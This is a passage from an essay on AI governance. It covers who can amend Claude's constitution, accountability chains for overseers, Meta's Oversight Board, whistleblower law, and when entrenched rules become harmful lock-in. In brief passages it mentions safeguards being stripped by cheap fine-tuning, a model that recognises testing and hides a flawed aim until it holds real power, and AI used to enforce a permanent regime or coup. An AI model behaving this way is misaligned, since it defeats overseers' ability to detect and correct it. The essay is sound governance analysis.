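Anthropic can change Claude's constitution without any outsider's approval. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes Amodei as suggesting in February that representative governments could have input into the constitution, but not "today", because legislation is so slow. Claude's refusal to help Anthropic seize power therefore protects the public much better against an employee who misuses Claude than against leaders who can retrain it. Anyone else who can retrain a model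 is dangerous too. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is obviously too early to make the constitution hard to amend, and for most of it he is right. The clause on seizing power is an exception, because it is hard to imagine a good reason to weaken it quickly. Anthropic could require an outside body's consent to any weakening, and let evaluators test whether each new version of Claude, including those built for governments, still refuses to help seize power. The state should not write the clause alone either, because it could define its own orders as lawful, and it may object to any refusal at all, as the Pentagon did.

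### Speed, consistency and someone to answer

The best argument for delegating more of the governing to AI systems is that human institutions are too slow. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, observes that AI can go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act. An AI that imposed a hold within a minute could stop an attack that would otherwise be over before a committee met.

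AI can also be more consistent than officials. For example, federal examiners rate banks more harshly than state examiners rate the same banks, and one AI system could apply a single standard. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions in New York City and estimated that, without jailing more people, an algorithm could prevent up to 25% of the crime committed by defendants awaiting trial. This was a simulation, and judges may care about things the algorithm ignored.

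Finally, an AI reviewer may have acquired a bias from its maker, even though it doesn't hope for a job at the company it reviews. The legal scholar Yuval Shany notes that Claude's constitution generally puts Anthropic's interests ahead of those of users and operators (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that Claude would review an Anthropic safety report impartially, though this doesn't prove that it would be lenient.

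A biased official usually affects only her own cases, whereas a flaw in one model affects every decision it makes. If the model's aims differ from the regulator's and it can recognise when it is being tested, the flaw may not show until the model has real power. A legislature would also have nobody to hold responsible. It can question an official, cut her pay or dismiss her, but a model it replaces has no career to lose, and the people who chose the model can blame the software. A named person should therefore answer for every decision an AI makes on a regulator's behalf.

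Whoever oversees an AI's work must still be able to do that work herself. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28% of patients before AI was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have contributed to the drop. Regulators could guard against a similar loss of skill by having staff review one report in ten without AI, which would also show how often people and the AI disagree. If those skills disappear, an agency may still have the legal right to take decisions back from the AI but no staff able to make them.

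## Who holds the overseers to account?

A regulator can check her AI software by reviewing one report in ten without it, but someone also has to check her. She may be lazy, mistaken or hoping for a job at the company whose reports she reads. An inspector could watch her but might have the same faults, so every overseer seems to need another, and no country has enough people to continue the chain forever.

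### Where the chain can end

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife. Plato had been more hopeful, and a speaker in his *Republic* finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the question in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He disagrees with some economists' view that a *Nash equilibrium*, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only her own strategy, is self-enforcing. These economists usually consider only the moves that the rules allow, but the true game also includes illegal moves, such as taking a bribe.

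In the strong version of Hurwicz's definition, enforcement succeeds if every illegal strategy is worse for a player than some legal one, whatever the others do. He thinks this is too strict, since a normally honest person may gain nothing by staying honest when everyone else cheats.

One of Hurwicz's solutions arranges the guards in a circle. Guard 1 protects the treasure, guard 2 checks on guard 1, guard 3 checks on guard 2, and guard 1 checks on guard 3. Hurwicz says this works if being watched makes people honest, which depends on whether the watcher is honest. Suppose a company offers a guard $100,000 to look away, and exposure would cost her $300,000. If her watcher is honest, she has a 60% chance of exposure, so she expects to lose $180,000 and refuses. If her watcher takes bribes too, the chance is 5%, so she expects to lose only $15,000 and accepts. The same circle can therefore stay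 honest or stay corrupt.

People's expectations of one another help to decide which outcome prevails. *Fundamental theory of institutions* (Myerson, 2009) extends Hurwicz's theory to allow for *focal points*, outcomes that people settle on because each expects the others to do so. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but that power was of little use once the staff expected one another to leave with him.

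Hurwicz also puts some faith in people he calls *intervenors*, whose ethics rule out corruption and who have the power or standing to discourage it in others. He thinks they may be rare but do exist. In the example, one intervenor is enough. If everyone knows that guard 3 won't take bribes, guard 2 refuses them because guard 3 is watching him, and guard 1 refuses them because guard 2 is watching him. This strengthens the case for relying on good character, as long as the honest person is in a position to watch somebody.

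A corrupt circle with no intervenor needs outside pressure to break it. If journalists and voters had a 40% chance of exposing a bribe, the guard would expect to lose $120,000 and would refuse it even if her colleagues were corrupt. Voters can end the chain because they suffer from bad enforcement themselves and can remove the officials responsible. Officials' ambition can also help. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until unelected senior judicial officials set up a sting. The arrests advanced those officials' careers.

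These answers work less well for AI. Voters can punish an overseer only if they find out what she did, and a wrongly approved model may cause no visible harm for years. People in other countries can't vote her out.

### The parts of accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a *forum*, which can be a person or a body such as a parliament or court. The actor has to explain and justify her conduct. The forum can question her and pass judgement, and she may face consequences.

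The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman often can't punish anyone, but can report to a parliament that can. Consequences also don't have to be frequent. According to Bovens, the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information.

By this definition, transparency isn't accountability, because an overseer can publish a report that nobody in particular has to read or has the right to question. Consultation before a decision isn't accountability either, because accountability comes afterwards. Under the White House accord, an AI auditor's forum is a committee of the audited company's own board. Members of a citizens' assembly usually have no forum, because they return to private life when the assembly ends.

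### Protection from pressure is protection from correction

An overseer who can lose her job for an unwelcome decision will make fewer of them. But if nobody can remove her, nobody can remove her for incompetence. Most ways of protecting overseers have a similar cost:

| Protection | Pressure it blocks | Problem it makes harder to fix | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dismissal over decisions | Revenge for an unwelcome ruling | A member who reasons badly | Let other people reconsider the ruling |
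| A long fixed term | Threats not to reappoint her | A member who has stopped working hard | Allow dismissal for neglect of duty |
| A permanent endowment | Budget cuts as punishment | A body that has outlived its purpose | Let an outside court redirect the money |
| Secret deliberation | Threats against individuals | Members who follow the staff's draft | Publish votes and reasons later |

For centuries, appeal courts have been able to overturn a judge's ruling without having any power over her salary or job, so she can make a mistake without fear of losing either. A review body could have the same limited power over an AI regulator.

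It also matters who can correct an overseer. A trustee can be independent of a company's management and still answer to a court or a public official. Independence and accountability conflict most when the only people able to correct an overseer are the ones she is supposed to check.

### Why three overseers may be little better than one

A government could let any one of several oversight bodies block a model's release, rather than having one body supervise another. If three bodies each wrongly approve 20% of dangerous models, and their mistakes are independent, all three will approve the same dangerous model only 0.8% of the time (0.2³).

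Now suppose half of each body's mistakes come from a shared cause that misleads all three at once, such as a test report from which the developer left out the worst results. The shared cause accounts for 10% of dangerous models. For each body to be wrong 20% of the time overall, it must wrongly approve a fraction q of the other 90%, where 0.1 + 0.9q = 0.2, so q is about 11%. The chance that all three approve is then

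0.1 + 0.9q³ ≈ 10.1%

This is more than twelve times the figure for independent mistakes.

Extra vetoes also stop good models. If each body independently blocks 10% of safe releases by mistake, the chance that at least one of the three does so is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Other arrangements make different trades:

| Arrangement | Dangerous models approved, independent mistakes | Dangerous models approved, half of mistakes shared | Safe models blocked |
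|---|---|---|---|
| One body | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Three, any one can block | 0.8% | 10% | 27% |
| Four, any one can block | 0.2% | 10% | 34% |
| Three, two must agree to block | 10% | 13% | 3% |

When the bodies share mistakes, adding a fourth catches almost no more dangerous models and blocks more safe ones. Reducing what the bodies share helps far more. If only a tenth of each body's mistakes had a shared cause, three bodies would all approve about 2.6% of dangerous models instead of 10%. When the overlap is large, letting two of the three decide may be better, because it lets through only slightly more dangerous models and blocks far fewer safe ones.

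Overseers can all make the same mistake if they depend on the same source for appointments, money or information. If one minister appoints the heads of all three oversight bodies, they may share his optimism. If one company pays them all, they may all fear losing the income. Information is probably the most important of the three sources, because an omission in the developer's data can mislead even people who are brave, honest and independently funded. At least one of the bodies should therefore run its own tests or talk to staff whom management didn't select.

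### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, funds its own overseer, the Oversight Board. Since 2020, the board has heard appeals against Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Many of its members are academics, journalists and former politicians.

Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust, and a company owned by the trust contracts with the Board's members and hires their staff. *Securing Ongoing Funding for the Oversight Board* describes contributions of $130 million and $150 million, which Meta can't take back and the trust can spend only on the Board. Members of the public had worried that Facebook could dismiss Board members, so its *Capturing Feedback* (2019) confirmed that only the trustees could. Under the Board's charter (2023), the trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content. A committee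 of the Board selects candidates for new seats. The charter also lets a majority of the whole Board send a panel's decision to a new panel before publication, so members can correct a ruling without punishing those who made it.

Meta kept some important powers, however. It appoints the trustees, and nobody can amend the charter without its agreement.

The Board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out could break the law. In 2024 the Board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. Its wider recommendations can affect far more people, but Meta only has to respond to them publicly within 60 days. One concerned the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", which had led to more removals under Meta's rules than any other word. Meta relaxed its ban, and the Board's data team later found that the number of daily posts containing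 the word and receiving more than 50,000 views had risen by 19.5%.

How often Meta follows the recommendations depends on who is counting. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a figure of 80%, but this includes recommendations that the company has only promised to explore. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives 74%, including work in progress and work that Meta says it already does. A breakdown in the same report, from August 2025, is less flattering:

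| What had happened to the recommendation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence showed that Meta had carried it out | 60 | 19% |
| Published evidence showed that Meta had carried out part of it | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reported progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta said it did this but published no proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined, omitted or reframed it | 72 | 23% |

So outsiders could confirm that Meta had at least partly followed about a third of the recommendations. A small wording change counts the same as the end of a ban, so this figure can't measure the Board's influence. But the Board deserves credit for asking for proof and for publishing numbers that weaken its own headline claim.

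### What happened when Meta changed course

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would loosen its rules on hateful conduct and replace its outside fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes. Users write these notes, which appear if contributors who normally disagree find them helpful. Meta had not consulted the Oversight Board, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks*.

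The Board could not suspend the new policies, because its binding power covers particular posts and it judges those mainly by Meta's own rules. In April it published its first decisions on the changes. It objected in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* that Meta had announced the changes "hastily", outside its regular procedure, and had not said whether it had first studied their effects on human rights. The Board made 17 recommendations, including that Meta study those effects now. In Bovens's terms, the Board could pass judgement on the policies, but only others could impose consequences.

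The Board may also have moved closer to Meta's position. Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) argues that the April decisions appear more permissive of harmful or discriminatory speech. That judgment is based on a handful of rulings, and the Board says the new policies did not affect their outcomes.

In November 2025 the Board accepted Meta's request for advice on which countries to leave out if it took Community Notes abroad, a much narrower question than whether to replace fact-checkers at all. In March 2026 the Board advised caution in countries with severe polarisation, long conflicts or a history of organised disinformation, and stressed that notes should not replace fact-checking. Meta replied in its *Community Notes PAO* (2026) that it would implement the main recommendation "in part".

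In September, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela. Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* quotes a network of fact-checkers that said this disregarded the Board's advice. Users couldn't yet see the notes, and Meta had kept its fact-checkers there for the time being, so a full launch would better show whether Meta will follow the advice.

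Meta also controls whether the Board survives. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that the company had cut the Board's funding significantly, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. Its sources mentioned budget pressure and changing priorities, and there is no evidence that Meta was punishing the Board for criticism. A month later, the Board announced funding to operate through 2028 in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*, in which Carozza, a Board co-chair, praised Meta's "leadership". Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, adds that the Board would like to work with AI companies too. That would require changes to its legal documents, and Meta has not moved the plan forward.

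The Oversight Board (2026) still criticised Meta publicly after the new funding. In October 2026 it objected to Meta removing accounts of American political activists before the midterm elections and restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's President Lula during his campaign. The co-chairs added that Meta still had no public measure of how well its election enforcement works, which the Board had requested after Brazil's 2022 election.

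Meta's design has therefore protected individual members better than the institution. The company can't dismiss a member for an awkward ruling, but it can ask the Board narrower questions and refuse to let it find other clients. It can also let the money run out, because making past payments irrevocable doesn't oblige a funder to make new ones.

An endowment would solve that problem. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) proposes one for a small institute that would study AI governance, to separate the funder from the research. The institute would cost about $12 million a year. If it spent 4% of its endowment annually, it would need $300 million, not much more than the $280 million or so that Meta has given its Board so far. The Board would need more, because Meta's 2024 commitment was for at least $30 million a year, which would take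 an endowment of at least $750 million at the same rate. The largest AI developers could afford that, but an endowment would make an overseer permanent even if it turned out to be a bad one, so the founding documents would have to let someone other than the donor replace the trustees.

### What outsiders need to see

Outsiders can spot some of these weaknesses early if they can read the rules. The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* shows that the Board publishes its charter, its trust agreement and the agreement for the company that employs its staff. Anyone who read the charter could have known about Meta's power over amendments years before the Board wanted to advise AI companies. Anthropic, by contrast, kept its full trust agreement secret for three years.

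Recorded dissents show how an overseer reached a decision. In April 2025 the Board published long minority opinions in cases covering six posts, so readers could see which arguments the majority had rejected. If an AI company's safety committee approved a release by four votes to three, it could publish the vote and both sets of reasons six months later, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Unanimity through several years of difficult releases would be suspicious, although a committee with only easy cases might never disagree.

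Published documents and dissents can't reveal what an overseer never learned. Outsiders often depend on employees to disclose it, and companies have ways to discourage them from speaking. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report.

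California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now bars AI developers from punishing some employees for reporting a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, give the employee who made a report monthly updates on their response, and inform their directors at least once a quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and if she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

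The act's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger in another team's work may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report illegal conduct, but much dangerous conduct is legal. The act covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists.

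European law is broader. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects staff, contractors and former employees, and lets them go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. The AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. An employee in San Francisco would probably find it hard to challenge a dismissal under European law, but she could still send the office information.

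American federal law mostly protects AI whistleblowers indirectly. Anthropic's staff gained some protection when the company listed its shares, because the law protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. That could cover a false statement to investors about safety tests, but not a reckless decision that the company described truthfully. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect people, including contractors, who report AI security flaws and dangers more generally.

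These laws mainly protect people who expose a developer, but someone who works for an overseer may need protection just as much. If a junior auditor objects when her firm softens a report to please a client, California's AI act doesn't cover her, because she isn't the developer's employee. The state's general law may not help either, because the audit is done under a voluntary accord and softening the report may not be illegal. Legislators could protect these workers by extending the act to auditors, evaluators and the staff of company trusts.

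A whistleblower's evidence is more useful if somebody can take it to court. A public advocate with the right to challenge approvals could do that. To avoid constant lawsuits, the law could limit these challenges to cases where the overseer ignored evidence, broke its own procedure or had a conflict of interest, and leave technical judgments to the experts.

### Questions to ask about any overseer

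| Question | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Who can remove its members, and for what reasons? | Members who fear punishment for an unwelcome decision |
| Who decides whether it will have money in three years? | A funder that can close it without dismissing anyone |
| What evidence does it get that the developer didn't select? | An honest overseer who makes the same mistake as all the others |
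| What can it stop without the developer's consent? | An adviser that the public mistakes for a regulator |
| Who can question it about an approval that goes wrong? | Pressure that comes only from companies whose releases it blocks |
| Who counts how often developers follow its advice, and what do they count? | Promises and unfinished work that pass for results |
| Could a member of its own staff safely report a softened finding? | A cover-up inside the overseer |
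| Who must agree before its powers can change? | A developer that can weaken it or stop it from adapting |

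## When does a lasting rule become a harmful lock-in?

Requiring four bodies to agree before anyone can change an overseer's powers makes it hard for a company to weaken those powers, but also for anyone else to fix them. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely the rule is to go wrong and what it would then take to change it.

### Stable, entrenched and locked in

Some rules have no special protection and last only because nobody bothers to change them. Swedes drove on the left for more than two centuries, until their parliament voted to switch and they moved to the right one morning in September 1967.

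*Entrenchment* provides that protection while still letting people change a rule if enough of them turn against it. Amending the US constitution normally takes two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Americans met those thresholds in 1919 to ban the alcohol trade and again in 1933 to repeal the ban.

In a *lock-in*, even very wide agreement may not be enough to change a rule. For example, an amendment to the United Nations Charter needs ratification by all five countries with a veto in the Security Council, and these are the countries with the most to lose from a change. The other 188 members could agree that an arrangement from 1945 is out of date and still fail to alter it.

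How hard something is to change depends on more than the law. Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish formal entrenchment from functional entrenchment, in which circumstances protect something that a simple majority could legally undo. If hospitals, banks and the army all came to depend on one company's AI, a legislature might be afraid to ban it even if it had the votes.

Lock-in becomes harmful when a rule is wrong, or turns wrong later, and the people who suffer from it have no practical way to change it. But lock-in isn't always bad. Few people would object to a ban on slavery that nobody could ever lift.

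### How AI could make lock-in last

Rulers have often wanted their arrangements to outlive them, but they have mostly failed because they died, their heirs disagreed and their servants didn't always obey. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the mental work people do, could remove these obstacles. They think institutions built on it could pursue a chosen set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

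They define lock-in by what an observer could predict. A feature of society becomes locked in when its long-run future, which had been notably uncertain, becomes much less uncertain. Lock-in is therefore a matter of degree, and it includes cases where rulers could change course but almost certainly won't.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a government that dominates the world might keep its constitution forever. It would train an AI to enforce the constitution and make every military and police robot obey that AI. It would store copies of the AI in several places so that no single attack could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, the government would reload the original to check that their goals were still the same. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant.

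As in an AI-enabled coup, such a government would no longer have soldiers and officials who might refuse its orders. It might also never need an heir. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI in the 1950s to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Even rulers who die could design successors who share their values.

A regime wouldn't have to achieve all this at once. It might first secure its power for 10 years, use those years to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Whether it works depends on how fast the risk of collapse falls. If the risk stays at 10% per stage, the regime will eventually collapse, though it has about a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or some 10,000 years. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the regime has about an 81% chance of never collapsing.

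One of the main objections is that competition might stop the risk from falling further, since a country that freezes its laws may fall behind a rival that adapts. MacAskill replies that one power might dominate the world, or that defence might become so much easier than attack that rivals could not exploit each other's weaknesses. Neither condition holds in 2026, when two great powers and several companies are competing.

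Another is drift. No constitution settles every unforeseen case. An AI trained in 2035 might have to decide in 2235 whether some new kind of digital mind counts as a citizen, and either answer would add to the original rules. Reloading the original AI could reveal that the system's goals had changed, but it would not help if the original's goals were subtly wrong from the start. Developers can't yet reliably give a model exactly the goals they intend, so anyone who attempted lock-in with today's methods might preserve goals that nobody chose.

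Finally, plagues, droughts and inventions have upset many regimes. MacAskill expects advanced AI to predict and manage most natural shocks, and he thinks inventions will become rarer as society discovers most of what there is to discover. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves wildly and then settles. The comparison shows that past upheaval doesn't guarantee future upheaval, but it assumes that history has a stable state to settle into.

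These objections are stronger against a regime that lasts a million years than against one that lasts a hundred, but a century would be long enough to harm everyone now alive.

### Jefferson, Madison and the rights of the living

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), Jefferson argued that one generation may not bind the next, because the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property without owning it or using it up. In his view, one generation is to another as one independent nation is to another, so it can't impose its debts or laws on those who follow.

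Jefferson concluded that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. He used a French table of deaths to calculate that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, and rounded up. He called enforcing a law for longer "an act of force, and not of right".

He expected the reply that people who dislike an old law can repeal it. But a repeal has to pass, and he listed unequal representation, factions, bribery and the many checks on any new bill as obstacles. A law with an expiry date ends without a repeal.

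Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), called the idea a great one but argued against most of it. A government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age. Each revision would create new factions, and the country might have no government at all if they failed to agree in time. He added that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens. A debt that paid for defence against conquest benefits people not yet born, so it is fair for them to help repay it.

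Madison thought that letting ordinary laws expire would cause the worst trouble. Most property rights depend on them, so property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people would fight over what came next. The uncertainty would discourage steady work and favour the shrewdest people. A developer whose safety duties were due to expire in 2030 would similarly have little reason to build an expensive testing laboratory in 2029. Madison preferred to assume that people consented to a law unless they showed otherwise.

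Madison and Jefferson disagreed less than this suggests. Madison had accepted in *The Federalist 49* that people need a constitutional way to decide on "great and extraordinary occasions", and he liked Jefferson's principle as a curb on unjust burdens. By 1816 Jefferson wrote that people should put up with moderate imperfections, and asked for a chance to revise the constitution every 19 or 20 years. A scheduled review like this avoids the gap in government that Madison feared, as long as the old rules stay in force until new ones replace them.

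AI raises a problem that neither man had to consider. Jefferson's 19-year limit depends on people dying. If the people or AI systems in charge never died, the original majority would never disappear, and by his arithmetic its laws would never expire. A case for renewing consent would then have to rest on the claims of everyone who had arrived since.

### Binding yourself and binding others

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The political theorist Jon Elster used this as his model of rational self-restraint in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), and many writers came to see constitutions similarly, as a society's protection against its own later weakness.

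Elster himself came to doubt the comparison. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he recalls the historian Jens Arup Seip telling him that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. The people who write a constitution usually disagree with one another, and each wants to restrain opponents and successors. A society also has no outside party to hold it to its rules, as Ulysses's crew kept him tied to the mast.

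Anthropic's history gives Seip's remark some support. The promise to pause training restrained the people who made it, and they withdrew it, whereas the founders' controlling share restrains other stockholders, who cannot remove it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a partial exception because it can elect directors whom the founders don't want.

In *Legislative Entrenchment*, the law professors Posner and Vermeule (2002) nevertheless defend the right of legislatures to bind their successors. They imagine a law that bans bicycles in the park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. A later simple majority could first repeal the two-thirds requirement and then the ban, so the requirement must also apply to its own repeal.

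Such a law would make a government's commitments more credible and could take a divisive subject off the agenda. Posner and Vermeule also argue that ordinary laws, which last until somebody repeals them, already strike one balance between stability and flexibility. A legislature may choose more flexibility by adding a *sunset clause*, which ends a law at a set date or event unless someone renews it, and they see no reason why it may not also choose more stability.

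Their opponents include Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003), in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, and Michael Klarman, who objects that present majorities should rule themselves. The comparison with sunset clauses also has a weakness, because a majority can restore an expired law with 51 votes out of 100 but may need 67 to repeal an entrenched one.

A party about to lose an election would be tempted to exploit that difference by using the 51 votes it still has to pass a rule that its successors would need 67 to remove. Requiring 67 votes to entrench the rule in the first place would make this much harder.

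### How long constitutions last

National constitutions show what happens to rules that people mean to last. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) recorded 792 of them in independent states between 1789 and 2006. They lasted 17 years on average. Half ended within 18 years, about 7% did not last two years, and only 19% lasted 50. The average was 32 years in Western Europe and about 10 in Africa.

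Jefferson's 19 years look like a good guess, but few constitutions ended in the calm review he wanted. A coup more than doubled the risk that a country would replace its constitution, and defeat in war raised it by about half. A new constitution doesn't necessarily bring new rulers. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 constitutions after 1844 and remained authoritarian for most of that time.

Elkins and colleagues studied how long constitutions last, using the statistical methods that medical researchers use to study patients' survival. Constitutions that were relatively easy to amend had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for relatively rigid ones. Giving a court the power to decide whether laws are constitutional, and so to reinterpret the constitution, was associated with a 43% lower risk of replacement.

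Constitutions also lasted longer when voters or an elected convention had ratified them, but only in democracies. A referendum under a dictator made no such difference. Detailed constitutions survived slightly longer too, which surprised the researchers. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, suggest that detail shows the negotiators could agree, and that specific promises give powerful groups a reason to defend the text.

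Norway's constitution dates from 1814. To amend it, a member must propose the change in one parliament, and two-thirds of a later parliament must approve it after a general election. By 2014, Norwegians had made 316 amendments in 67 different years. They turned a monarchy into a parliamentary democracy and extended the vote to all men in 1898 and all women in 1913, without replacing the document.

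A two-thirds majority after an election isn't an especially low barrier, so Norway's formal rules can't fully explain its readiness to amend. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), Ginsburg and Melton measured *amendment culture*, a country's shared attitude to changing its constitution, by how often the country had amended its previous one. They found that it predicted amendments better than the formal barriers did. This weakens the lesson of the 70% and 13% figures, because drafters control the voting threshold but not the habits of the people who will use the constitution.

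A constitution can also outlast the limits in it. In the 1990s and 2000s, the constitutions of Argentina, Brazil and Colombia stayed in force, but presidents won amendments that let them stand for re-election.

### A rule that ages

Suppose a safety rule is right today but has a 3% chance each year of becoming wrong, because models or the ways people misuse them have changed. After 20 years, the chance that it has become wrong is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. After 50 years, the chance is about 78%.

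A rule about who may approve a release might age that slowly. A list of dangerous capabilities to test for could easily have a 20% chance of going out of date each year. Suppose officials review each rule at regular intervals and fix any fault they find. The table shows how much of the time each rule would be wrong, on average:

| Time between reviews | Rule with a 3% yearly chance of going wrong | Rule with a 20% yearly chance |
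|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 10% |
| 5 years | 7% | 40% |
| 20 years | 25% | 78% |

A five-year review would suit the approval rule but would leave the list of tests out of date 40% of the time. A single interval for every law, as Jefferson proposed, would therefore be a poor choice for AI. The calculation also overstates the benefit of review, since real reviewers miss faults and sometimes replace a good rule with a worse one.

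### When a supermajority helps

The usual defence against bad changes is to require more votes. This works well only if bad changes are less popular than good ones. Suppose support for each type of proposal is spread evenly over the ranges below:

| Support for good changes | Support for bad changes | Pass by simple majority | Pass by two-thirds majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–90% | 30–70% | All good, 50% of bad | 58% of good, 8% of bad |
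| 40–80% | 40–80% | 75% of good, 75% of bad | 33% of good, 33% of bad |
| 30–70% | 50–90% | 50% of good, all bad | 8% of good, 58% of bad |

When good changes are more popular, the higher threshold blocks most of the bad ones and lets more than half of the good ones through. When both are equally popular, it just means fewer changes, which helps only if the average proposal does more harm than good. When bad changes are more popular, the few changes that get through are nearly all bad.

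Who votes is as important as how many votes a change needs. If a company's founders and employees all own shares, a proposal to weaken an expensive safeguard could win 80% of their votes more easily than a proposal to strengthen it. Adding voters who bear the risk but don't share the profit would probably do more good than raising the threshold from 80% to 85%.

Someone may also meet a high voting threshold by manipulating the vote. In March 1933, Hitler's government needed a two-thirds majority in the German parliament to pass the Enabling Act, which let his cabinet make laws on its own. The act passed by 444 votes to 94 after the government kept the Communist deputies out and surrounded the rest with armed stormtroopers.

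### Choosing between the tools

Supermajorities are only one way to make a rule last, and other tools suit other dangers:

| Tool | What it guards against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority | A narrow majority that won't last | A minority keeps a bad rule in place |
| Delay before a change takes effect | Panic or pressure of the moment | The change comes too late in an emergency |
| Staggered terms | One leader replacing every overseer at once | Members with outdated views stay for years |
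| Sunset clause | A temporary power that becomes permanent | Opponents block the renewal of a useful safeguard |
| Scheduled review | Neglect | Reviewers find faults and nobody fixes them |
| Fixed procedure, open content | Technical rules that fall behind the technology | Whoever controls the procedure controls the content |

Delays impose little burden and are underused in AI governance. Norwegian voters elect a new parliament before it decides on a proposed constitutional amendment. An AI company can't wait for an election, but it could publish any proposal to weaken its safety policy 60 days before adopting it, which would give outsiders time to object.

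A sunset clause favors a rule's opponents, because the rule ends if legislators do nothing. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it, and its opponents never had to win a vote for repeal. If a developer's duty to report dangerous incidents had an expiry date, the industry could end it just by keeping Congress from renewing it.

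Legislators should therefore put sunset clauses mainly on powers, and let limits on power continue until somebody repeals them. For example, an emergency power to withdraw AI models should expire, but citizens should keep the right to challenge such an order. By this test, it makes sense that Anthropic's founders' share has an end condition while the trust's share has no end date, although the founders could remain for decades.

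The person who holds a power must also not control its renewal. The Enabling Act had a sunset clause under which it would expire in 1937, but by then Hitler's party was the only legal one, and parliament renewed it.

Keeping procedures fixed while leaving the content of the rules open to change is the best general approach for AI, where technical rules quickly become outdated. But a procedure can also become a lock-in, as it has in the UN Security Council. An AI treaty that gave today's leading developers a permanent veto over new standards could have the same fault, even if the standards were easy to change.

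### The danger of keeping everything open

Entrenching nothing and leaving decisions to later generations works only if those generations can still decide. While legislators keep their options open, one company or government may gain a lead that lets it decide for everyone.

MacAskill argues that even a small lead could become decisive if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose two projects follow the same path, with one three months behind the other. If capability grows at a constant percentage rate, the leader is always ahead by the same factor. But suppose the growth rate rises with capability, so that the leader's capability after *t* months is proportional to 1/(24 − *t*) and the follower's to 1/(27 − *t*). The leader starts only 12.5% ahead, but is twice as capable as the follower after 21 months and four times as capable after 23. Real growth would hit limits before the formula reached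 infinity, but by then the leader might be far enough ahead to stop anyone from catching up.

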